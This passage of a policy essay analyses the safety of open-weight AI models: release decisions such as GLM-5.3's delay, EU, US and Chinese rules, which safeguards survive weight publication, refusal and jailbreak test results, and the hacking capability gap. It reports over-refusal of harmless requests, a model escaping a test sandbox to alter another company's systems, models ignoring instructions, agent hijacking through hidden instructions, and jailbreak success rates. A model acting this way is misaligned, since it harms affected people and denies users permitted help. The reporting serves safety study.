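Premise 4 is much weaker for accidents than for deliberate misuse. Suppose the clinic had bought an appointment agent built on the same open-weight model, and the agent deleted the clinic's bookings. The clinic would complain to the company that sold the agent, and might cancel. That company has much the same motive to prevent accidents as a proprietary developer, and it can do a lot to prevent them. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the agent's permissions and the isolated environment in which it runs.

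### What developers do before they publish

Some leading open-weight developers have done little publicly on safety. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in early 2026 without a safety evaluation. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Such a framework sets out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. According to The Next Web, Z.ai also did not answer a journalist's questions about this.

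SaferAI, an outside nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 instead. It set the model tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it. GLM-5.2's lack of refusals suggests that Z.ai had not put much work into safety, though a high refusal rate isn't the same as safety, since it also blocks people with good reasons to ask.

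*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was somewhat more favourable and called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Z.ai published the weights on 16 June and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, so anyone could download the model for three weeks before then.

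Other developers have taken more care. OpenAI postponed its own open-weight models in the summer of 2025 to run more safety tests. A bad release could have damaged the reputation of its large proprietary business. A company that sells a service and publishes weights under the same name has a reason to be careful that a purely open-weight developer lacks.

### The delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai did something similar a year later. On 14 August 2026 it presented GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that to their knowledge this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay in releasing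 weights on safety grounds (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*).

Z.ai had caused the problem partly on purpose. It built GLM-5.3 from the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from further training, which included practice at finding vulnerabilities. The company wanted a model that could find flaws, but the training also made the model much better at exploiting them. Z.ai wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4.

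According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said that its systems screened risky requests and monitored the model's work, and that it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks while still helping with bug fixes, teaching and authorised tests. Of these safeguards, only the training could be released with the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people changed or used the model after publication.

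It then published the weights as planned. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the release to 25 August, three days early, but Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates it to 28 August. People downloaded the model 94,403 times within about a week, and the model card later showed 410,074 downloads in a month. The card gives scores on 16 benchmarks, none of which measures whether the model refuses harmful requests. Cornelißen concludes that outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved.

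Later tests suggest that they achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards running. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and prefers restricted access, so an independent replication would be useful. On 17 September, again about three weeks after the weights came out, CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most hacking-capable open-weight model. In October, the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers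 say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

The delay also cost Z.ai little. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model as available through Z.ai's subscriptions and API while the weights were still unreleased, so for two weeks the company had no other hosts to compete with. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of hacking, and that restriction has no end date. Z.ai may have acted out of real concern, or because the Trump administration was considering rules for open-weight models. Either way, the delay counts against the strongest version of premise 4, because an open-weight developer had a reason to wait, though not enough of one to withhold the weights.

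The licence also requires some hosts to pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. This applies to companies that offer the model as a service and whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $10 billion in any twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The requirement could make the largest cloud companies more careful, and it could also protect Z.ai's own hosting business from their competition. Smaller hosts need no review, and the clause does not apply to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that Z.ai published under the permissive MIT licence. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times, almost five times as often as the full model.

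### Whether safety methods reach open-weight models

Proprietary companies have published a good deal of safety research that open-weight developers can use, so the companies' spending may protect more than their own services. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay from 2025, mentions Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a way of training a model to judge and revise its own answers by a written set of principles. It also cites OpenAI's warning that penalising a model for bad thoughts in its written reasoning may teach it to hide them. Any developer with the computing power can apply both.

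The same essay gives reasons for keeping other work private. A company that customers regard as the safest has an advantage to protect. Publishing a method that stops a model from cheating would also help rivals commercially, because the method makes models more useful. A company may prefer not to publish a safeguard that it finds too expensive to use itself. More ordinary reasons are that writing up research takes time and that details of a successful attack can help attackers. The author thinks these probably explain most unpublished work, and describes parts of the argument as speculative.

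Calvin French-Owen, who had left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished, but Leo Gao, who worked there, said that it published most of its research relevant to extreme risks. The Financial Times reported a six-month embargo at Google DeepMind on "strategic" papers about generative AI. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new abilities. The published terms don't appear to cover methods for dealing with them, and neither Z.ai nor Moonshot signed.

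Some safety training may spread without anyone's permission. Developers can train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation, and those answers include refusals. The Hugging Face user who disliked GLM-5.3's refusals wrote that they used "exactly the same language and reasoning" as Claude's. If this one user's impression is right, Z.ai obtained some of Anthropic's safety training as a by-product of copying Claude's abilities. The user asked Z.ai to filter out such refusals next time, and distillation passes on safe behaviour only as long as the copying company is willing to keep it.

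Free methods make safety cheaper, but the developer still has to pay for the extra training and testing, and may lose users who dislike the result. The clearest example is GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's tasks even though researchers had described refusal training in detail years before Z.ai released the model. Z.ai probably lacked a sufficient reason to use such methods more than it lacked access to them. Proprietary companies' work on filters and monitoring helps even less, because these safeguards work only if the model's host chooses to run them.

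### Duties on developers in Europe and California

Law could give open-weight developers the missing incentive for safety, and the European Union's AI Act is the broadest attempt. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also applies to foreign developers that make a model available in the EU.

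The EU's AI Act exempts developers from writing technical documentation for regulators and business customers if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

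As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active weight for each word fragment of text. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion weights at a time, so it would cross the 10²⁵ line after 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 4 × 10¹⁰), or about 42 trillion, fragments. A developer could train such a model on 30 trillion fragments, for a total of 7.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, and stay below the line. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, and the Commission can designate a model below the line as a systemic risk if it is capable enough. Still, a developer with an efficient design can build a model close to the best in the world without triggering the presumption.

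The Commission's 2025 guidelines deny the exemption to licences with special terms for large users. Z.ai would therefore probably lose the exemption for the full GLM-5.3 model because of its review clause, even though that clause has something to do with safety. Flash could keep the exemption.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 and has no exemption for open weights. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model of that size when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The law does not set a level of safety that companies must reach, and the penalties go to the state, not to victims.

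SB 53's threshold for training compute is also ten times higher than the EU's. By the same rule of thumb, a model like GLM-5.3 would have to be trained on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach it. Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion active weights, would need nearly as many. SB 53 may well cover Meta because of its other models, but the duty to report on a new release might not apply to its open-weight models.

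### The American review that leaves out open weights

The US government has its own voluntary testing programme for advanced models. The White House finalised the framework in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so what is known about it comes from reporting. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, revealed that the framework would exempt open models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes the exemption as covering American open-weight models, whereas MacCarthy reads it as covering Chinese ones too.

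MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the exemption makes no sense. During a hacking test, an outside tester's setup error let Meta's proprietary Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy asks why that plan should exempt the newer model from the tests the older one underwent.

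Testing before release is more useful for an open-weight model than for a proprietary one, because the developer can't withdraw the weights after publishing them. The usual objection is that testing is pointless because anyone can strip out the model's safeguards, but a reviewer can measure what the model can do with its refusals removed while the developer can still decide not to publish it. MacCarthy answers the objection differently, arguing that users can also remove a proprietary model's safety features by fine-tuning it. That comparison is weak, since a company that offers fine-tuning can inspect the data and close the account.

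Testing is effective only if a model can fail. MacCarthy wants governments to ban models that fail and enforce the ban through sites such as Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. The AI reporter Tony Peng objects that weights spread around the world in minutes and that a ban would stop only law-abiding users. Both are partly right. Removing a model from these services would deter casual misusers and most businesses, but an organised criminal group would keep its copy. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, also says policymakers should focus more on the firms that provide access to models. Those firms, the hosts in the dental clinic example, are the easiest part of the chain for a regulator to find.

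### Chinese rules and export controls

Most of the leading open-weight developers are subject to Chinese law. China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China and hold the provider responsible for what the service produces. They largely don't cover publishing weights for foreigners to run. According to The Next Web, Graham Webster of Stanford notes that Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic hacking or biological misuse. Z.ai can therefore comply with the rules and still publish a model that helps foreigners write attacks.

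American export controls have affected proprietary models more than open ones. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but exempted open-weight models, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The Commerce Department reasoned that the economic and social benefits of free publication "currently outweigh the risks", according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. On 19 November 2026 it formally removed the export-control category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

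The government can still act against a single company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No developer could obey such an order for weights it had already published. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

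Chips are one such point. The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides substantial computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for "substantial" is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule could make it harder for Z.ai or Moonshot to train and host their next models. But it applies equally to careful and careless developers, so it gives them no reason to add safeguards.

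A law requiring a licence to publish weights might also conflict with the US constitution. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include the protections for speech.

### Liability for modified models

Fines and reviews don't compensate anyone. To get compensation, the clinic would have to sue, and in the United States it would mostly rely on ordinary negligence law. It would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the break-in. The developer could reply that a criminal chose to attack, and that the security firm had removed the refusals the developer had built in. The MIT licence also disclaims all liability, but that binds the people who accept the licence, not a clinic that never saw it. The clinic would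 first need to find out which model the attacker used, and if the attacker ran it at home, the only records are on the attacker's computer. Even if the clinic won, it might be unable to collect from a developer in China.

The security firm is the most obvious defendant because it removed the model's refusals, but European rules on AI models would hardly apply to it. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Removing safeguards takes far less. For a model trained with 7.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, the threshold is 2.4 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning it on 10 million word fragments takes about 6 × 4 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁷ = 2.4 × 10¹⁸, a millionth of the threshold.

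The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. Whoever substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as its maker. A company that builds a free model into a product it sells is liable for the whole product, which gives businesses such as the seller of the appointment agent a stronger incentive to make their products safe.

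However, the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts an "uncensored" model is probably exempt. The courts will have to decide whether Nvidia or Alibaba is exempt when it gives a model away to sell chips or cloud services. The directive also allows only individuals to claim, and only for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost personal data. A patient whose treatment went wrong because the files were locked might have a case, but the clinic could not use the directive to recover its $400,000.

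## Which safeguards survive the publication of weights

Premise 3 of the argument from incentives is that a company's spending on safety protects only the service it runs. Of the seven safeguards in the following table, only refusal training comes with the weights. The other six depend on control of the computers that run the model, so whoever runs a downloaded copy has to supply them or go without.

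| Safeguard | Company's own service | Commercial host with downloaded weights | Stranger's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Applies to every request | Applies unless the host offers an altered copy | Applies until the user removes it |
| Input and output filters | The company runs them | The host decides whether to run any | None, unless the user wants them |
| Monitoring | Covers all customers | Covers that host's customers | None |
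| Account bans | The user loses the model | The user loses one supplier | There is no account to close |
| Identity checks | The company can reserve risky uses for known customers | The host can do the same, but its rivals may not | None |
| Patches | Reach everyone at once | The host chooses whether to install them | The user can keep the old version |
| Withdrawal | Ends access | Ends access through that host | Impossible |

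### The safeguards one by one

Anyone who has the weights can remove refusal training with little effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes such training as "often easily reversible". An unmodified copy still refuses as its developer intended, and many private users will never modify theirs. But people who want a model without refusals can download one that somebody else has altered, so only one person has to do the work.

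Filters can hide a weakness in the model behind them. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release, in versions with different safeguards switched on. With the biological filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Every version with the full production safeguards refused all of these requests, so customers would not have noticed the gap in the model's training. If OpenAI had published the weights of that early version, people could have run it without the filters, and it would rarely have refused such requests.

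Suppose refusal training stops 90% of harmful requests and filters catch 90% of the rest. Of 1,000 harmful requests, 100 get past the training and 10 get past both. A host that runs the weights without filters lets through 100, and a user who also removes the refusal training gets answers to all 1,000. In practice, the two safeguards are more likely to fail on the same requests, since wording that gets past the training may also get past the filters. Removing one safeguard therefore usually lets through fewer additional requests than this calculation implies.

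Monitoring catches misuse that is visible only across many requests. Someone planning a break-in may ask for one harmless-looking program at a time, and a proprietary company can connect the requests because they all pass through its computers. With an open-weight model, the same person can divide the work among several hosts, each of which sees only a fragment, or run the model privately. That privacy is also a large part of the appeal of open weights, and AISI lists among their benefits that no data goes back to the model's provider. The developer can't watch for abuse without taking that benefit away from legitimate users, such as a law firm with confidential files.

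A ban from OpenAI cuts off a user's access to its models, at least until they manage to open another account. If a company hosting an open-weight model bans someone, they can rent the same model from another host the same day. They can also do without a commercial provider, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out about Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Identity checks have the same weakness. Z.ai could limit the later GLM-5.3 to selected security partners only until it published the weights.

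The loss of identity checks matters most for work that has both good and bad uses. A security tester hired to attack a company's network may send the same request as a criminal. Refusal training has to treat the two alike, because the model receives only the text. A provider that checks its customers' identities can help the tester and turn the criminal away.

Patching or withdrawing a model requires control over the copies people use. Commercial hosts will often install a corrected version, since newer versions tend to be better in other ways too, but they may keep the old one for customers whose software depends on it. AISI lists permanence as an advantage of open weights, because no provider can change or discontinue a model that someone has built on. But permanence also means that a jailbreak that works on GLM-5.2 today will always work on an unprotected copy.

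Premise 3 is therefore nearly true for six of the seven safeguards. Refusal training is the exception, and its value depends on how well it works and whether people leave it in place.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI measured GLM-5.2's refusals in its July 2026 assessment. It accessed American models through their makers' services, with the same filters the public gets. It downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers without adding filters, as a private user would.

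CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with attacks, including sabotage, malicious code and ways to evade common defences. Each request had a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and kept the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 on 10 tasks from ExploitBench, and it never refused. In each task, the model receives a flawed version of the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, together with the fix. Working as an agent for up to 300 messages, it has to build an attack that exploits the flaw.

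On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied more often and gave more detail than the American models, though it complied less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI did not score whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gives wrong instructions would do as badly on this test as one that gives correct ones.

Other testers met even less resistance. SaferAI saw no refusals, according to The Next Web. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on attacks against simulated networks. It found its work "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the tasks a few times.

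These findings are consistent if GLM-5.2 responds more to a stated bad purpose than to the work requested. CAISI's 30 requests included such a purpose. Its exploit tasks involved offensive work without one, and the exercises from AISI and SaferAI probably did too. CAISI explains its own two hacking results in much the same way. This pattern makes the refusals a weak barrier, because an attacker doesn't have to reveal a bad purpose. Stricter training would stop more attackers, but it would also stop more of the people who build such exploits to learn which flaws to fix first.

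Claude Opus 4.7 refused too often for SaferAI to score it on hacking, but those refusals are harder to interpret. The public version can include filters for dangerous subjects, so a tester who gets no answer may not know whether the model or a filter declined. If filters caused most of the refusals, a published copy of Opus 4.7 would refuse much less. SaferAI's comparison fairly represents what an attacker faces, since it sets a guarded service against a model without added safeguards. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic is much better than Z.ai at training models to refuse.

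All these tests left GLM-5.2's refusals in place. CAISI calls its results a lower bound because they measure only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI, when preparing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, fine-tuned them to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking before measuring the risk. That approach is more informative about a determined attacker, while ordinary refusal tests are more informative about people who use the model without modifying it.

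The resistance to agent hijacking in GLM-5.2's weights may last longer than the model's refusals, because it protects the user, who has good reason to keep it. Refusals protect other people from the user, so a user with bad intentions wants to remove them. In a hijacking attack, an outsider hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, a calendar event or a document, to try to make the agent work for them. CAISI tried 31 public attacks and chose the best for each situation, but none hijacked GLM-5.2. Against attacks that an automated system kept improving, the model held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American models.

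### Kimi K3 and newer open-weight models

Moonshot's Kimi K3 also helped with attacks. British and American government testers gave it ExploitBench tasks and a simulated company network to break into. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its safeguards prevented neither kind of work. The testers published this result on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, so users tampering with the model can't explain it. They ran only a small selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. They had also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the assessment compares the models' capabilities, not the companies' safeguards.

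Open-weight models differ widely in how often they comply with plainly harmful requests. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, took 735 requests that a model ought to refuse, concerning hacking, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. It ran each of 15 open-weight models as an agent five times on every request, in an environment cut off from the internet, and had other models judge whether they had helped. On average the models complied in about 15% of runs, as 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reported on 4 December. The rate was 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and 8.4% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but 44.2% for M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese developer MiniMax.

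Repeating a request made a model more likely to comply at least once. Within five attempts, models did so for 28.8% of requests on average, and M3.1 Flash did so for 68.3%. If every attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, five attempts would succeed 1 − 0.85⁵ = 56% of the time. The actual average is lower, which means that models refuse many requests consistently and comply with others only some of the time. A host could notice a customer who keeps sending the same forbidden request, but someone with a private copy can repeat it unobserved.

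The models complied more often with requests for fraud (18.9%) than for hacking (11.6%). They complied in 26.9% of cases when they began by using a tool, but in only 2.1% when they began with a written reply. In 29.5% of cases, the model took an action before refusing. If an agent has access to real accounts, a late refusal may offer no protection. Arena tested no proprietary models this time, so its results don't show whether those models do better.

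Some open-weight models refuse too much. In *RefusalBench*, a public comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 is one of nine models that reliably refuse clearly dangerous biology requests. But it also refuses 91% of the harmless ones, compared with 3% for the proprietary Grok 4.20. CAISI also included Kimi K2.6 in its comparison, but found GLM-5.2 the most reluctant of the Chinese models to answer sensitive biology questions. The two sets of questions must differ a lot, which is a reason not to rank models on either one alone.

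*Toward a safer future* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduces a safety index. Models earn credit for refusing harmful requests and for answering their harmless counterparts, with more weight on the refusals. The index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias. To simulate a motivated misuser, the company tests proprietary models through their makers' services and open-weight models locally without filters. This still understates the risk from open-weight models, because a motivated misuser could also remove the refusals. But it overstates the risk when a business runs an open-weight model behind good filters, since customers never use the model without them.

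### Robotic health attendants

Refusals also matter outside weapons development. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) simulated a hospital-room robot that cares for patients and is controlled by a language model. They gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions, one at a time, such as to ignore a sounding emergency alarm or give a patient medication labelled for someone else. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged each response, counting it as a violation if it breached at least one of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The researchers checked 45 of these judgements by hand and found them sound.

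The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models. The developer alone doesn't explain the difference, since Google's proprietary Gemini models averaged 28.0% and its open-weight Gemma models 64.4%. That gap could reflect greater care over the models Google sells, but also Gemma's small size, since small models did worse.

Nakao and Takemoto used a regression to estimate how size and age each affected the violation rate of the open-weight models, with other factors held constant. They measured size on a logarithmic scale, on which each tenfold increase counts equally. A model one standard deviation larger than average had a violation rate 10.5 percentage points lower, and a model one standard deviation newer had a rate 13 points lower. The sample included models as small as 0.6 billion weights and many from Meta's ageing Llama 3 series,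 which had an average violation rate of 80.7%, but no GLM or Kimi models. The 72.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to the large open-weight models of late 2026.

Age doesn't account for the whole gap between proprietary and open-weight models, because the proprietary models did better than open-weight models of the same age. Size may account for much of the rest. Nobody outside the companies can check, since the regression requires the number of weights, which the companies keep secret.

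The worst proprietary model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 93.3%. OpenAI still offered this old model through its API at the time of the test, so a company's ability to withdraw a model protects people only once the company withdraws it.

Filters probably contributed little to the proprietary models' advantage here, because companies design them mostly for subjects such as weapons and hacking, and an order to push a patient out of bed resembles neither. If so, the advantage came mainly from the weights, and a published copy would keep it until somebody changed the model. Across all 72 models, the violation rate had no clear connection with the rate at which a model refused harmless instructions, so the safer models were not simply refusing everything. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the more cautious, however, and refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions.

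A hospital that used an open-weight model would want it to be safe, but two obvious measures helped little. Fine-tuning for medicine lowered the violation rate in only 7 of 14 models. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly before and after each instruction reduced the average violation rate of the 17 worst models from 90.1% to 84.6%. The reminder also made one small medical model useless by raising its refusal rate for harmless instructions from 7.0% to 96.3%.

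### When proprietary safeguards fail

Testers get past proprietary safeguards too, sometimes for little money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four proprietary models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, but the estimate was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. At that time, the refusals and filters of those two services were not much better against an attacker with a few hundred dollars than safeguards the attacker could delete.

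Newer models do better but can still be jailbroken. In Gray Swan's tests, a single jailbreak attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons and a 2.9% chance with biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break, at 0.3% per attempt. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's open-weight family, was the easiest, at 11.4%.

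A low success rate per attempt is reassuring only if something limits the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1.4% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.986⁵⁰). If the company closed the account after 10 attempts, the chance would be about 13%. The attacker could open more accounts, but identity checks make that harder. Monitoring and bans make imperfect refusals considerably more useful, but neither applies to a private copy of an open-weight model.

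The company can also fix the problems testers find. SecureBio reported GPT-6.2 Astra's missing refusals to OpenAI in preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November and released the model on 17 November. The corrected model refused every request on the task even with the filters off. An open-weight developer could make the same correction, but only a correction made before publication would reach every copy.

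Companies can also loosen safeguards. SecureBio regularly gives the same 542 biology prompts to models from ten developers. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57% in early November 2026. That change helped biologists, and most of the other models changed little. But customers can't predict such changes, and a safety test of a proprietary service may be out of date a month later, whereas a test of a downloaded model stays valid as long as nobody alters the copy.

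## The capability gap and the risk that a release adds

Removing a model's safeguards matters only if the model can do something dangerous without them. In late 2026, the best open-weight models can do roughly what the best proprietary models could do three to seven months earlier, depending on the task and the tester. Releasing a model at that level does not necessarily add risk, because some attackers already have other tools that are just as good.

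### General ability

Raschka measures the gap as the number of days between the release of an open model's weights and the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched or beaten its score on a general index. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026 and Amazon's Ergo 175 days in December 2026. These figures show no steady trend. They also leave out models that companies were using privately, which may have reached the same scores earlier.

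The gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot published its weights, and 93 days behind on 3 December. A model's gap is therefore smallest on release day. If a better open-weight model came out every 90 days, each 64 days behind at release, the average gap would be 64 + 45 = 109 days.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses its own general index to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones on average. It put the lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months for the first months of 2026. The four-month lag is about as large as the difference in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

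The measured gap between open-weight and proprietary models can depend more on the choice of test than on the date of measurement. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones, but 8 to 10 months behind on the eight whose questions are private. Developers can train a model on public questions, either deliberately or because the questions appear in text from the internet.

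GLM-5.2's scores fit that explanation. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. Their scores were much closer on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software faults, at 75.3 and 81.0. The gap may also be wider on PortBench because the test is harder. On GPQA Diamond, an easier public science test, all the models CAISI listed scored above 90, so the test could hardly show a gap.

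The same caution applies to developers' own comparisons. On Kimi's website, Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2%) and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%). That result alone would suggest the gap had nearly closed.

### The British hacking tests

Testers have measured hacking better than any other dangerous ability. In July 2026, AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older proprietary models on two kinds of exercise.

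The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as attacking a website or breaking a cipher. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 call for one to three years of experience in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model could process up to 2.5 million word fragments per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

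The other exercise was an attack on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when it was new.

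Together, these results give a gap of 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The simulated network had no defenders, and the attacker faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that a model could successfully attack a well-run company. However, AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

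The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. Extra runs help with steps that the model sometimes gets right, but not with steps that it can never do.

A bigger budget can make a large difference even within one run. Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks and measured their ability by time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the longest tasks a model can usually complete. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when it could process ten million word fragments instead of two million. That fivefold increase in budget more than tripled the time horizon, a larger difference than the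 one between open and proprietary models. Lyptus estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind, and time horizons had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best proprietary models could.

### Complete attacks

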